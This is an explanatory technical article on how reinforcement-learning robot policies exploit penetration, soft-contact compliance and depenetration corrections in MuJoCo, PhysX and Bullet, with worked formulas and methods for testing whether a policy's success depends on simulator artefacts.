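# How learned robot policies exploit contact penetration and soft-contact models in simulation

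## What does it mean for a robot policy to exploit contact penetration?

A physics simulator computes how bodies move and push on one another. Robotics researchers use simulators to train policies, which are learned functions that map what a robot senses to motor commands. Training on real robots is slow and wears them out, whereas a simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel and reset each one automatically when it falls. But simulated solid bodies can overlap by a small distance, called the penetration depth, before the simulator pushes them apart, and many training setups let parts of the same robot pass through each other altogether. Real solid bodies can't overlap or pass through each other. A rubber fingertip dents when it presses on a cup, but the rubber and the cup never occupy the same space. A policy that gets its score from such an overlap, or interpenetration,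 has learned behavior that works only in simulation.

### One step of a simulation

A simulator advances time in short steps, which last 2 or 4 milliseconds in most of the robot benchmarks that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. In each step, the simulator detects collisions, then computes contact forces, then performs integration (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023, *Contact Models in Robotics*).

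Collision detection uses only geometry. For each pair of nearby bodies, the program finds a point on each surface, the direction between them (the contact normal) and the signed distance $d$, or gap. The gap is positive when the bodies are apart, zero when they just touch and negative when they overlap. The penetration depth of overlapping bodies is $-d$.

The contact solver then starts from the velocity each body would have at the end of the step without contact, given gravity and the motor torques, and computes forces that change those velocities enough to keep the bodies from penetrating each other. A force on a robot's foot also moves the knee, the hip and the other foot, so the solver has to compute all the forces together.

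Integration moves the bodies. The new velocity is the old velocity plus acceleration times the step length, and the new position is the old position plus the new velocity times the step length. The cycle then repeats, and the program computes nothing about what happens between steps.

### The non-penetration rule

Ideal rigid contact obeys a rule that engineers know as the Signorini condition. The gap is never negative. The contact force only pushes (the ground cannot pull on a robot's foot). And force acts only where the gap is zero. In symbols, with $f_n$ for the force along the normal:

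$$0 \le d \;\perp\; f_n \ge 0$$

The sign $\perp$ means that the product of the two quantities is zero, so at least one of them is zero. While a foot is in the air, there is a gap and no contact force; once it is on the ground, the gap is zero and the force is as large as needed to hold the robot up.

A simulator has to apply this rule in jumps. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write it for the gap at the end of the step, where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $v_n^+$ the velocity along the normal after the contact force has acted:

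$$0 \le \frac{d}{\Delta t} + v_n^+ \;\perp\; f_n \ge 0$$

Without contact force, a foot 1 mm above the floor and falling at 0.5 m/s would drop 2 mm in a 4 ms time step and end 1 mm inside the floor. The rule limits its descent to 0.25 m/s, so the solver applies just enough force to slow the foot to that speed, and the foot ends the step exactly on the surface.

There would be little to exploit if every simulator solved this rule exactly, but the rule gives no formula for the force. At zero gap it allows any force from zero upward, so a graph of force against gap is vertical there. Le Lidec and colleagues name that infinite steepness as a reason contact problems are hard to solve. Some simulators keep the rule and accept numerical error, which makes their contacts hard. Others replace the vertical line with a slope, which makes their contacts compliant, or soft, so that a loaded contact rests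 at some non-zero depth.

### Where the overlap comes from

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and the simulators behind them, traces overlap to three stages of the step.

One source of penetration is the integration of motion over a time step. Many solvers restrain only the velocities of bodies that already touch. A foot just above the floor at the start of a step is therefore not restrained, and at 0.5 m/s it can be 2 mm deep before the solver next runs. The depth is roughly speed times time step, so halving the step roughly halves the depth. A solver that enforces the gap at the next position avoids this error. Abuelsamen cites one such simulator, Dojo, in which simulated feet stayed above the floor at every time step tested. Le Lidec and colleagues hold that stepping methods cannot avoid penetration without an extra, computationally intensive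 correction. This fairly describes the common schemes, which save computation by freezing the contact geometry at the start of the step.

Compliance enters earlier, when the program sets up the contact equations. The modeller gives each contact a stiffness, and the bodies settle at the depth where the contact force balances the load. For example, a load of 50 newtons on a contact with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre produces 1 mm of penetration. The stiffness in principle describes a material, but it may instead be chosen to make the equations easier to solve, as with the soft contacts of the widely used simulator MuJoCo. Either way, as Abuelsamen points out, whoever sets the stiffness also sets the depth.

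The force computation adds its own error when the solver stops before it converges. Bullet and PhysX, two other common simulators, have long relied on a method that corrects the contact forces one at a time, using the current guess for all the others. Each correction affects the neighbouring contacts, so the method sweeps through them all repeatedly, and the user sets the number of sweeps. With too few sweeps, some forces are still too weak, and those bodies move into each other during integration. The remaining error is larger when a heavy body presses on a light one and when many contacts share a load, and both happen when a robot hand holds a small object.

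It is unknown which source of penetration matters most in a grasp; Abuelsamen found no measurement of this in the literature he surveyed. Whatever the source, the simulator must then separate the bodies, a correction known as depenetration, and the speed of separation is another setting. This correction matters here because it pushes on the bodies in a way that no real floor or object would.

### Why training finds rare errors

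Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, which is a number computed at each time step, such as forward speed minus a penalty for energy use. The policy starts out roughly random and runs in the simulator. Each run is called a rollout, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. After each batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions that preceded high returns more likely. The algorithm does not check whether a high return came from good walking or from a flaw in the simulated floor.

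Training runs enough simulation steps to find flaws that an engineer would probably miss. It can take billions of calls to the simulator, according to Le Lidec and colleagues. Suppose a flaw in the contact solver appears once in ten million steps on average. An engineer watching ten-second simulations at 2 ms per step sees 5,000 steps in each, and would have to watch about 2,000 simulations to expect to see the flaw once. A training run of a billion steps would encounter it about a hundred times at the initial rate, and if the flaw raises the return, each encounter makes the next one more likely. The engineer also tends to simulate sensible motions, while a half-trained policy moves erratically and reaches joint angles and collisions that nobody would think to test.

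Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave part of this a mathematical form, which they call simulation optimization bias. Write $J(\theta)$ for the true expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ for the estimate from $n$ randomly varied simulations. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta J(\theta)$$

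The best score in simulation overstates, on average, the best performance actually available, even when the errors in individual scores cancel out, because the top-scoring policy is likely to be one that the errors favoured. The proof concerns randomly drawn quantities such as mass and friction and does not specifically address contact solvers, but selection works the same way on any error that treats one policy better than another. Overlap errors are arguably worse because they need not cancel out.

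Researchers saw this behavior long before the current generation of robot policies. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve digital creatures and controllers. One of the paper's four categories covers cases in which the search found and exploited a bug that the researchers did not know about. Lehman and colleagues chose the accounts from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection shows that such exploits happen but not how often.

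These exploits matter because most training is meant for sim-to-real transfer, which means running the trained policy on a physical robot. In *Physical AI*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) describes transfer as routine for walking robots and harder for manipulation, where contact, deformation and vision all differ from their simulated versions.

### Artifacts, errors and exploits

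Overlap alone is weak evidence that a policy is exploiting the simulator. A four-legged robot that stands with its feet half a millimetre inside a simulated floor would stand just as well half a millimetre higher, and many other artifacts are just as harmless. Le Lidec and colleagues found that the choice of contact model and solver hardly changed how well a simulated quadruped kept to its commanded velocity on flat ground. A little compliance can even make a simulation more realistic. *Physical AI* gives the example of a rubber fingertip, which a calibrated soft contact may describe better than a perfectly rigid one.

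Suppose the simulated floor is so soft that the feet sink 5 mm, and the policy times its steps to match. On concrete, every foot lands early and the robot stumbles. The error degrades transfer, but the policy gained nothing from it, because it could have scored as well if it had trained on a hard simulated floor. Contact errors can also lower a policy's reward. Zhou and colleagues traced an episode in which the learned policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket correctly. PhysX then registered a nonexistent overlap between the can and the basket wall and removed it within a single step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, it flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way.

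A contact exploit is a learned behaviour whose reward depends on a contact, or on a missing contact, that the real bodies could not reproduce. For example, a policy might be rewarded for getting a peg to the bottom of a hole that is 1 mm too narrow for it. A real peg would stop at the rim. In a simulator that tolerates a millimetre of overlap, the policy can learn to press on the peg until it slides through the wall of the hole, and earn the full reward.

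*Midas* (2022) provides a real example close to the imagined peg. It trained a policy in Bullet to put a peg in a hole, and in many of the successful runs the peg visibly cut into the container. The policy trained in the Midas simulator, which forbids intersections, produced no such overlaps. This strongly suggests an exploit, but settling the question would take one more experiment, because a run can contain an overlap and still succeed for another reason.

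### Removing the overlap

The experiment tests whether the behaviour would still earn its reward if the overlap were removed. The standing quadruped passes and the oversized peg fails. The can in the basket is the opposite of an exploit, because removing the false overlap restores its reward.

To check whether a policy's success depends on the simulator's physics settings, *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful trajectories with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding the behaviours that no longer succeed. Zhou and colleagues built a stricter version for their audit, a tool that reproduces a recorded episode bit for bit and then reruns it with one physics setting changed, so that any difference in the outcome is due to that setting. When they limited how fast PhysX may separate overlapping bodies, 18 of LingBot-VA's 23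 failures on the can task became successes. They were looking for failures caused by the simulator, but the same procedure would also work for finding successes caused by it.

A policy can fail when the contact model changes even if it never exploited penetration. The robot that timed its steps to a soft floor may fall over on a hard one without ever having profited from the softness. Changing the solver can also break something unrelated. On another of the basket tasks, Zhou and colleagues limited the separation speed throughout and let LingBot-VA choose its actions afresh, and its success rate dropped from 87.5% to 50%. The policy may have relied on fast separation, or the limit may only have disturbed some contact that the task legitimately needs, and the two can't be distinguished from the success rate alone. So a convincing case for an exploit also has to show how overlap led to reward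 in the rollout. Overlap in the reference, the pose or motion that a designer gave the policy to imitate, is not evidence of what the policy did.

Contact exploits come in four main forms, and the way to test a policy without the overlap differs for each. A walking or jumping robot can sink its feet into the ground and gain force as the simulator pushes them out; the test is to use a floor that returns no more force than a real one would. Limbs can pass through each other when self-collision is switched off, because the simulator then computes no contact between them; the test is to switch it back on. A hand can hold an object by sinking its fingers into it; the test is whether the grip survives when the fingers stop at the surface. Finally, a policy can push a part, such as a peg, through a solid wall. *IndustReal* (2023), a project on robotic assembly, treated some overlap between parts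 as unavoidable in simulation, but one version of its training method ignored the return of any episode in which the parts overlapped by more than 1 mm.

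## How does a soft contact turn overlap into force?

The simplest soft contact is a spring and a damper that the simulator switches on whenever two bodies overlap. Engineers call this penalty contact. Write $\delta$ for the penetration depth and $\dot\delta$ for the speed at which it grows (the letter $d$ is needed below for a setting in MuJoCo). The force along the contact normal is

$$f_n = k\,\delta + c\,\dot\delta$$

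where $k$ is the stiffness, in newtons per metre, and $c$ the damping. When the formula turns negative the simulator sets the force to zero, since otherwise the damper would pull on a foot that is leaving the floor quickly.

A body at rest has $\dot\delta = 0$, so the spring alone carries its weight:

$$\delta = \frac{mg}{k}$$

In this model the overlap produces the force that holds a body up, so a body resting on the floor must sink into it. A body ten times as heavy sinks ten times as deep. A designer who wants less overlap has to stiffen the spring, but the time step limits how stiff it can be.

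### The limit on stiffness

The program computes the spring force at the start of a step and holds it until the next one. A real spring weakens as the body moves out, but this one keeps pushing at full strength for the whole step. Let $h$ be the time step and $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$ the natural frequency of the body on its spring. A body released at depth $\delta$ then moves outward by $h^2\omega^2\delta$ in its first step. If $h^2\omega^2$ is 0.01, that is a hundredth of the depth, and the simulated motion follows the real one closely. If it is more than 4, the body ends the step more than $3\delta$ on the other side, and on a spring that acts in both directions every swing is larger than the last. The step therefore has to satisfy $h < 2/\omega$, a limit that MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the simulator's documentation on its mathematics, also gives for explicit integration. In terms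 of stiffness,

$$k < \frac{4m}{h^2}$$

With a 2 ms step, the contact stiffness under a 1 kg body can be as high as 1,000,000 N/m, at which the body sinks only 0.01 mm. The limit falls with the mass. For a 50 g object held between two fixed fingers, it is 25,000 N/m per finger, because both springs act on the same small mass. A 10 N squeeze then sinks each finger at least 0.4 mm into the object, and more in practice, because usable stiffness values are well below the limit.

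The damper also has a limit. Acting alone, it multiplies the body's velocity by $1 - hc/m$ in each step. If $hc/m$ exceeds 1, the body reverses direction at every step, and if it exceeds 2, the body also speeds up.

### Returned energy and created energy

A spring contact can help a policy without breaking any law of physics. An undamped spring stores the work that compresses it and gives all of it back, so a floor made of such springs acts like a trampoline. A robot hopping on it needs less motor work than it would on concrete. The only error is that the simulated floor is springier than the real one.

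Time steps can also create energy. For example, suppose a 1 kg body, with gravity ignored, hits a spring with a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m, which is the stability limit for a 2 ms step. The body starts a step exactly at the surface, moving down at 0.5 m/s. Its depth is zero, so no force acts on it, and it ends the step 1 mm deep without slowing. The spring then pushes with 1,000 N for 2 ms, which changes the speed by 2 m/s. The body leaves at 1.5 m/s, with nine times the energy it arrived with, because it entered the spring without doing any work against it.

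The result depends on when the body crosses the surface. With the same settings, it can come back at anything from a third to three times its arrival speed. A softer spring narrows the range. The usual integration step exactly conserves the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2\delta^2 - h\omega^2\delta v$, where $v$ is the inward speed. It follows that an undamped bounce can multiply the energy by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - h^2\omega^2/4}$$

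That is a gain of 1% at $h\omega = 0.2$ and 33% at $h\omega = 1$. At $h\omega = 2$ the formula gives no bound. A soft spring simulated with a short time step adds almost no energy, but a stiff spring with a long time step can add energy that the robot did not supply. A gait that repeats in time with the simulation steps could in principle gain energy every time it hits the surface.

Overlap that doesn't result from simulated motion adds energy at any contact stiffness. If an episode starts with the robot's feet 5 mm inside a floor with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the contact spring at each foot starts with about 0.6 joules that no motor supplied. Damping is the usual protection because it removes energy both as the foot sinks into the floor and as it moves back out.

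### How MuJoCo computes the force

MuJoCo specifies the acceleration each contact should have and then computes forces that come close to producing it, rather than using the penalty law. According to its documentation, a spring and damper respond only to position and velocity. The resulting force doesn't account for the motor torques and other forces acting at that moment, so each step makes a new error that later steps have to correct.

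For a single contact without friction, the program first computes $a_u$, the acceleration the contact would have with no contact force. Accelerations are positive when they separate the bodies, so $a_u = -g$ for a body on the floor. The program also needs $A$, the inverse inertia at the contact, which is the acceleration that one newton of contact force would cause. For a free body pushed through its centre, $A = 1/m$. For a robot's foot, $A$ also depends on the leg and everything attached to it. With many contacts, $A$ is the matrix $JM^{-1}J^\top$, where $M$ is the robot's inertia matrix and $J$ converts joint velocities into velocities at the contacts.

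Next comes the reference acceleration, the motion that would remove the overlap:

$$a_{\text{ref}} = k\,\delta + b\,\dot\delta$$

This resembles the penalty law but yields an acceleration instead of a force. Here $k$ is a virtual stiffness, in metres per second squared for each metre of depth, and $b$ is a virtual damping. The difference in units matters a great deal for light objects.

The solver then finds the contact forces $f$ that minimise

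$$\tfrac12 f^\top (A+R)\,f + f^\top (a_u - a_{\text{ref}})$$

subject to the rules that contacts only push and that friction stays within its limit. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. $R$ is the regulariser, a positive number for each contact that puts a price on force. If $R$ were zero, a pushing contact would get exactly its reference acceleration, and the contact would be hard. MuJoCo does not allow that. For one contact the solution is

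$$f = \frac{a_{\text{ref}} - a_u}{A + R}$$

or zero, if the formula comes out negative.

$R$ also determines contact forces that rigid-body physics leaves undetermined. For a rigid four-legged robot on a rigid floor, infinitely many divisions of the weight among the four feet would keep it standing. In a real robot, slight bending determines the division. In the simulation, exactly one division minimizes the objective once $R$ is included.

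The modeller sets $R$ through a number between 0 and 1, the impedance $d$:

$$R = \frac{1-d}{d}\,\hat A$$

$\hat A$ is an estimate of $A$ that MuJoCo normally computes once, from the robot's initial pose. When the estimate is right, the resulting acceleration is $d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,a_u$. With an impedance of $d = 0.95$, this is 95% of the reference acceleration $a_{\text{ref}}$ plus 5% of $a_u$, the acceleration without the contact.

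The depth at rest follows in two lines. A contact at rest has no acceleration, so $a_u + Af = 0$. Putting that into the solution for $f$ leaves $Rf = a_{\text{ref}} = k\delta$, and therefore

$$\delta = \frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{\hat A f}{k}$$

For a free body resting on one contact, $f = mg$ and $\hat A = 1/m$. The mass cancels, so light and heavy bodies sink equally far. Because $k$ sets an acceleration, the contact spring's stiffness in newtons per metre increases with the body's mass.

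### The two settings

In MuJoCo, users set $k$ and $b$ indirectly through two parameters, `solref` and `solimp`, described in its model-building guide, *Modeling*. `solref` holds a time constant $T$, roughly how long the contact takes to remove an overlap, and a damping ratio $\zeta$, which default to 0.02 s and 1. A ratio of 1 is critical damping, the smallest that stops a spring from oscillating, and lower values make the contact bouncy.

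`solimp` describes how the impedance changes with depth, and its defaults are 0.9, 0.95, 0.001, 0.5 and 2. The impedance starts at 0.9 at the surface, rises to 0.95 at a depth of 0.001 m and stays there. The last two numbers shape the curve in between. With $d_w$ for the final value, 0.95, the conversion is

$$b = \frac{2}{d_w T}, \qquad k = \frac{d(\delta)}{d_w^2\,T^2\,\zeta^2}$$

If the impedance is constant, the resting depth simplifies to

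$$\delta = (1-d)\,T^2\zeta^2\cdot \hat A f$$

The last factor, $\hat A f$, is the load expressed as an acceleration. Depth grows with the square of the time constant, so a contact that takes twice as long to respond sinks four times as deep.

The time step also limits these settings. MuJoCo keeps the time constant at two steps or more unless the user switches off a safety flag. At exactly two steps and critical damping, the damping term cancels the whole approach speed in a single step, and a shorter time constant would make the body rebound. With a 2 ms step, the shortest permitted time constant is 4 ms, a fifth of the default, so most of the penetration depth in a default contact at that step comes from the chosen setting rather than a numerical limit.

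`solref` can also give the virtual stiffness and damping as negative numbers. This format allows zero damping, which makes collisions perfectly elastic. The default contact is critically damped, so a body that strikes it leaves, ignoring gravity, at about 14% of its arrival speed and with less than 2% of its energy.

In September 2026 MuJoCo added an integration method called `discrete`, which evaluates the contact spring at the end of the step instead of the beginning. This keeps contacts stable at any time constant. If a contact is too stiff for the step to resolve, the method by default substitutes the stiffest contact that does not rebound, which adds damping. According to the documentation, the method is still changing.

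### Three worked depths

With the default settings, a body resting under gravity on one frictionless contact sinks 0.37 mm. The formula for constant impedance, with $d = 0.9$, gives a slightly larger depth of $0.1 \times 0.02^2 \times 9.81$, or 0.39 mm, because it ignores the small rise in impedance at that depth. A box resting on four corners puts a quarter of its weight on each and sinks about 0.1 mm.

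Raising the time constant to 0.1 s makes the contact much softer. The body now sinks beyond 1 mm, where the impedance is 0.95, and comes to rest at a depth of $0.05 \times 0.1^2 \times 9.81$, or 4.9 mm. This is deep enough to see in a video of a walking robot.

Suppose two fingers that cannot move squeeze a 50 g object with 10 N from each side, under the same default settings. The inverse inertia is $1/0.05$, or 20 per kilogram, so the load is equivalent to an acceleration of 200 m/s², about twenty times gravity. Each finger sinks $0.05 \times 0.02^2 \times 200$, or 4.0 mm, into the object, which is about ten times as deep as the same object sinks into a table it is lying on.

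The overlap is deeper with real fingers because they can move. If each fingertip behaves like a 50 g mass, $\hat A$ doubles and so does the depth. Halving the object's mass also doubles the depth. A default contact on a 50 g object acts like a spring with a stiffness of only 2,500 N/m, compared with 50,000 N/m on a 1 kg object. The ordinary penalty law behaves the opposite way. Its resting depth grows with the object's weight, but its squeezed depth is force divided by stiffness, whatever the object's mass.

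In MuJoCo, penetration depth is independent of the effective mass when the load is gravity, which gives every mass the same acceleration, but not when the load is a fixed squeezing force, as the documentation's formulas show. The documentation is easy to misread on this point because it describes the depth "under a constant external load" as independent of the effective mass.

The 4 mm figure is calculated, and Abuelsamen found no paper in his survey that reports how deep a fingertip sinks under a grasping load. The depth also depends heavily on the contact settings. The same squeeze produces about 0.3 mm of overlap with a time constant of 4 ms, and 0.08 mm with the default time constant and a constant impedance of 0.999. A smaller $R$ makes the contact problem harder to solve accurately, which is partly why the defaults are soft.

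A robot sinks deeper into the floor when it lands than when it stands. In the same approximation, a body that hits a critically damped contact at speed $v$ reaches a depth of $vT/e$, where $e \approx 2.72$. With default settings, that is 7 mm at 1 m/s and 22 mm at 3 m/s. This fits a test that Abuelsamen cites, in which a simulated Atlas humanoid dropped in MuJoCo overlapped the floor by tens of millimetres.

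The same arithmetic applies outside MuJoCo. *Rigid constraint model*, part of the documentation for the newer simulator Genesis World, describes the same soft formulation and parameter convention. It scales stiffness by inverse inertia so that light and heavy bodies respond alike. Its default lower bound on the time constant is 0.01 s. At that bound, with MuJoCo's default impedance, the squeezed 50 g object would sink 1 mm on each side. Abuelsamen adds that MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version, keeps both parameters, and that Isaac Lab, a training framework usually associated with PhysX, can run on it. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which contact model a policy trained on if the paper names only the framework.

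### Force across a gap

The convex problem also produces an error in the other direction. It can push sliding bodies apart when they are no longer touching.

The cause is the way it handles friction. Coulomb's law limits the friction force to $\mu$ times the normal force, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, and a sliding contact sits exactly at that limit. In exact rigid contact, a normal force also requires that the bodies are not separating. Convex models merge these conditions into a single one, that the contact force and the contact velocity are perpendicular:

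$$f_n v_n + f_t \cdot v_t = 0$$

Here $n$ marks the components along the normal and $t$ those along the surface. For a sliding body, friction opposes the motion with strength $\mu f_n$, so the condition becomes

$$f_n\,(v_n - \mu\,|v_t|) = 0$$

A normal force can therefore act on a sliding body only if the body is also rising at $\mu$ times its sliding speed. The body rises until the gap reaches $h\mu|v_t|$, then glides at that height while the floor still supports it. Le Lidec and colleagues credit this distance to earlier work by Anitescu.

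They also show the effect on a 1 kg cube with a friction coefficient of 0.4, dragged by a force that grows from 0 to 20 N in one second. Newton's law gives the cube a final speed of about 6.5 m/s, and at that speed the formula gives a height of 2.6 mm above the floor for a 1 ms time step. The error in the cube's path shrank in proportion to the time step. In a related test, they gave a cube an initial push along the floor, and it bounced. Its energy clearly differed from the exact solution, while a solver for the exact contact laws matched that solution closely.

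The perpendicularity condition explains the energy error. While the body rises, the normal force adds exactly as much energy to it as friction removes, so energy that should have become heat raises the body instead. A sliding foot therefore gets some lift that a real floor would not give it, although the contact adds no net energy.

The effect is more visible in some simulators than in others. MuJoCo applies a contact force only when the distance between surfaces falls below a margin that the modeller sets. With the margin at zero, the force ends as soon as the surfaces part, so the error appears as extra lift during the overlap rather than as steady gliding. Drake's contact model belongs to the same convex family, and Abuelsamen reports a gliding distance in Drake that its developers say does not vanish as the time step shrinks. This is odd because the distance should be proportional to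 the step. The contact damper probably explains this, because it reacts to the same spurious separation speed however short the step is.

Contacts are also soft along the surface. In that direction the reference acceleration has a damper but no spring, so a steady sideways load makes the contact creep. An object can slowly slide out of a simulated hand under a load that real friction would resist. Beker and colleagues identify lift-off and creep as artefacts that convex relaxations can introduce. MuJoCo offers an extra pass that suppresses the creep by recomputing friction without the regulariser, but according to its documentation, this pass can cause instabilities.

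Le Lidec and colleagues call it an open question whether the force at a distance matters in practice for robotics. Robots mostly slide slowly, and at 0.1 m/s, with $\mu = 0.5$ and a 2 ms time step, the gap is 0.1 mm.

### Is a soft contact more realistic?

MuJoCo's documentation defends its soft contact model as physically realistic and treats hard contact as just another approximation. It argues that every real material deforms and that robot builders usually make the parts that touch the world soft on purpose. When a compressed surface pushes two bodies apart, a normal force and a separating velocity exist at the same time, which the hard contact law forbids. An object resting in a soft surface should rise a little when something pushes it sideways.

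Le Lidec and colleagues reject that defence for MuJoCo's regulariser. Compliance should depend on the two materials, but MuJoCo derives it from the inertia of the bodies. They find no physical justification for this and call the added compliance a "numerical trick" that makes hard problems solvable but worsens the simulation. In their experiments, compliance along the surface also eliminated dry friction, so contacts that should have stuck oscillated sideways.

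Physical compliance and a numerical regulariser enter the equations in the same place, so the equations alone can't show which one accounts for the softness, but comparing penetration depths can. Suppose two blocks have the same size and the same rubber surface, but one is hollow and weighs 50 g while the other weighs 500 g. Real fingers squeezing them with 10 N would dent both about equally. MuJoCo's defaults give a depth of 4 mm for the light block and about 0.6 mm for the heavy one. Hollowing out a block doesn't soften its rubber surface, so Le Lidec and colleagues are right that the softness under the defaults is numerical rather than physical.

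Their criticism does not apply to soft contact in general. A modeller can measure how far a particular fingertip dents and choose parameters that reproduce it, though the fit would need adjusting for an object of a different mass. MuJoCo's guide recommends the direct stiffness format for fitting parameters to measurements. A convex model can also start from material stiffness. *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* (Castro, Permenter and Han, 2021) does this for Drake, with formulas that express the contact force in physical terms, and Le Lidec and colleagues consider Drake's way of setting compliance an improvement. Even a well-fitted MuJoCo contact computes each force from the present position and velocity as if every surface had already sprung back from its last contact, which a foam pad under a fast-stepping foot may not have done.

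## How do Bullet and PhysX create overlap and correct it?

In their usual settings, Bullet and PhysX hold a body up by cancelling its velocity toward the floor. This works equally well at any depth, so they do not need overlap to push, unlike a soft contact. Any overlap is therefore an error that a separate correction has to remove. For exploits, the correction matters more than the overlap because it can give a robot speed that its motors did not produce.

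### Stopping the approach

The contact solver in these engines computes an impulse at each contact, which is the contact force multiplied by the time step $h$. Le Lidec and colleagues write the non-penetration rule in terms of velocity:

$$0 \le \lambda \;\perp\; v_n^+ - v^* \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the impulse, $v_n^+$ is the velocity at which the surfaces separate after the impulse, and $v^*$ is a target velocity that the engine sets. With a target of zero, touching bodies may rest or move apart but may not approach each other. The rule does not include depth, so a foot 10 mm inside the floor satisfies it as long as the foot sinks no further.

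For a single contact the solution is immediate. If the surfaces would separate at velocity $v_n$ without the contact (negative when they approach), then

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{v^* - v_n}{A}\right)$$

where $A$ is the inverse inertia at the contact, read here as the velocity change that one newton-second causes. With several contacts, both engines have long relied on repeated sweeps, a method called projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS). For contact $i$ it computes the current velocity $v_i$, counting all the impulses found so far, and updates

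$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda_i + \frac{v_i^* - v_i}{A_{ii}}\right)$$

Two stacked blocks show what remains when the sweeps stop early. A block of mass $m$ lies on the floor with a block of mass $M$ on top, and gravity gives both a downward velocity of $gh$ during the step. The floor contact stops the lower block. The upper contact then finds the upper block still falling and evens out the two velocities, which starts the lower block moving into the floor again. Each sweep multiplies the remaining velocity by $M/(M+m)$, so after $n$ sweeps the blocks are still falling at

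$$gh\left(\frac{M}{M+m}\right)^{n}$$

For equal blocks, four solver sweeps leave 6% of the velocity. If the upper block is 100 times as heavy, they leave 96%, and the pair sinks 0.24 mm in a single 5 ms step, almost as far as it would with no floor. Most engines reduce the error by starting each step from the impulses of the previous one, which helps only with contacts that persist between steps.

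Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube. The solvers that work contact by contact hit their iteration limit, normally 10,000 in these experiments, before converging, and the simulated motion was unrealistic. By the formula above, 10,000 sweeps at a mass ratio of a million still leave 99% of the velocity. Solvers that treat all the contacts together handled the same stack.

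PhysX users can make the mass ratio infinite by using a kinematic body, which follows a prescribed path whatever pushes on it and behaves as if it had infinite mass. If two kinematic bodies squeeze an object between them, the object can end up deep inside their geometry, according to the *Rigid Body Dynamics* chapter of NVIDIA's PhysX manual.

### Overlap from motion

If an engine constrains only bodies that already touch, a foot falling at 2 m/s can sink up to 10 mm into the floor during a 5 ms step. The average depth is 5 mm if the foot is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the step.

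A thin body can pass through another without the simulator detecting any contact, which engineers call tunnelling. The simulator checks positions only once per step, and two shapes overlap only while one of them travels the combined thickness of both. A 2 mm wire crossing a 1 mm metal sheet overlaps it for 3 mm of travel. At 2 m/s the wire moves 10 mm between checks, so the simulator misses the crossing about 70% of the time. Even when it detects the overlap, it can push the wire in the wrong direction. Le Lidec and colleagues describe collision detection as returning the shortest displacement that separates two shapes. Once the centre of the wire has passed the middle of the sheet, the shortest way out is on the far side, so the correction pushes the wire the rest of the way through.

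PhysX reduces both problems by creating contacts early. Every shape has a contact offset, and PhysX creates a contact once the gap between two shapes is smaller than the sum of their offsets. The default offset is 2 cm per shape in metric units, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, so contacts start at a gap of 4 cm. The solver can then let the foot close the gap and stop it at the surface. With a 5 ms step, this works for approach speeds up to 8 m/s, so PhysX at its defaults should not let the foot in the example sink 10 mm. But early contacts require more computation, and NVIDIA advises keeping the offset only slightly larger than the minimum needed to avoid jitter. With an offset of 1 mm per shape, the speed limit falls to 0.4 m/s.

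Two shapes settle at a distance equal to the sum of a second setting, their rest offsets. If the sum is negative, the shapes overlap at rest by that amount. This overlap is deliberate, and useful when the collision shapes are slightly larger than the visible ones. A rest offset of zero doesn't always prevent overlap. In *Physx rigid body dynamics resting contact*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found resting objects intersecting at that setting and removed the overlap by adjusting the offset.

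For fast or thin bodies, PhysX also offers continuous collision detection, which checks a body's path between time steps as well as its position at each step. The swept version stops a body at its first impact and by default discards the rest of that body's time step. It can miss contacts caused by fast rotation, and PhysX disables it between the links of a single robot. The speculative version enlarges the contact offset according to a body's motion. It catches contacts caused by rotation, but it can fail when the solver accelerates a body through an obstacle within one step. Both versions are off unless the user enables them. Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* gives a sample setup for contact-rich manipulation with a time step of 1/120 s and the swept version off.

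### Free energy from the correction

Because the velocity rule ignores depth, engines bring depth in through the target:

$$v^* = \beta\,\frac{\delta}{h}$$

This is Baumgarte stabilisation. The factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the penetration depth $\delta$ that the correction is meant to remove in each step. Bullet lets users set $\beta$ through the error-reduction parameter, while PhysX sets it internally. According to an answer in the forum thread *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5 for rigid bodies?*, $\beta$ is fixed at 0.8 in PhysX 4 and adaptive in PhysX 5.

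With a correction fraction of 0.2, a penetration depth of 10 mm and a time step of 5 ms, the target velocity is 0.4 m/s, which moves the body out by 2 mm in the first step. If the engine keeps that upward velocity, a free body can rise by $v^2/2g$, or about 8 mm. For a 10 kg robot, this is 0.8 joules of energy that the motors did not supply.

From a depth of 10 mm, a rise of 8 mm does not clear the floor, so this body merely comes up to the surface. Ignoring small stepping errors, a body hops clear when

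$$\delta > \frac{2gh^2}{\beta^2}$$

which is 12 mm with these settings. The factor matters a great deal. At 0.8, the same overlap gives 1.6 m/s and a rise of 13 cm, and anything deeper than about 0.8 mm produces a hop. For a given depth, a shorter time step makes the launch faster, because the engine removes the same fraction in less time. On a legged robot the target velocity applies at the foot, and the trunk gets less of it if the leg can fold.

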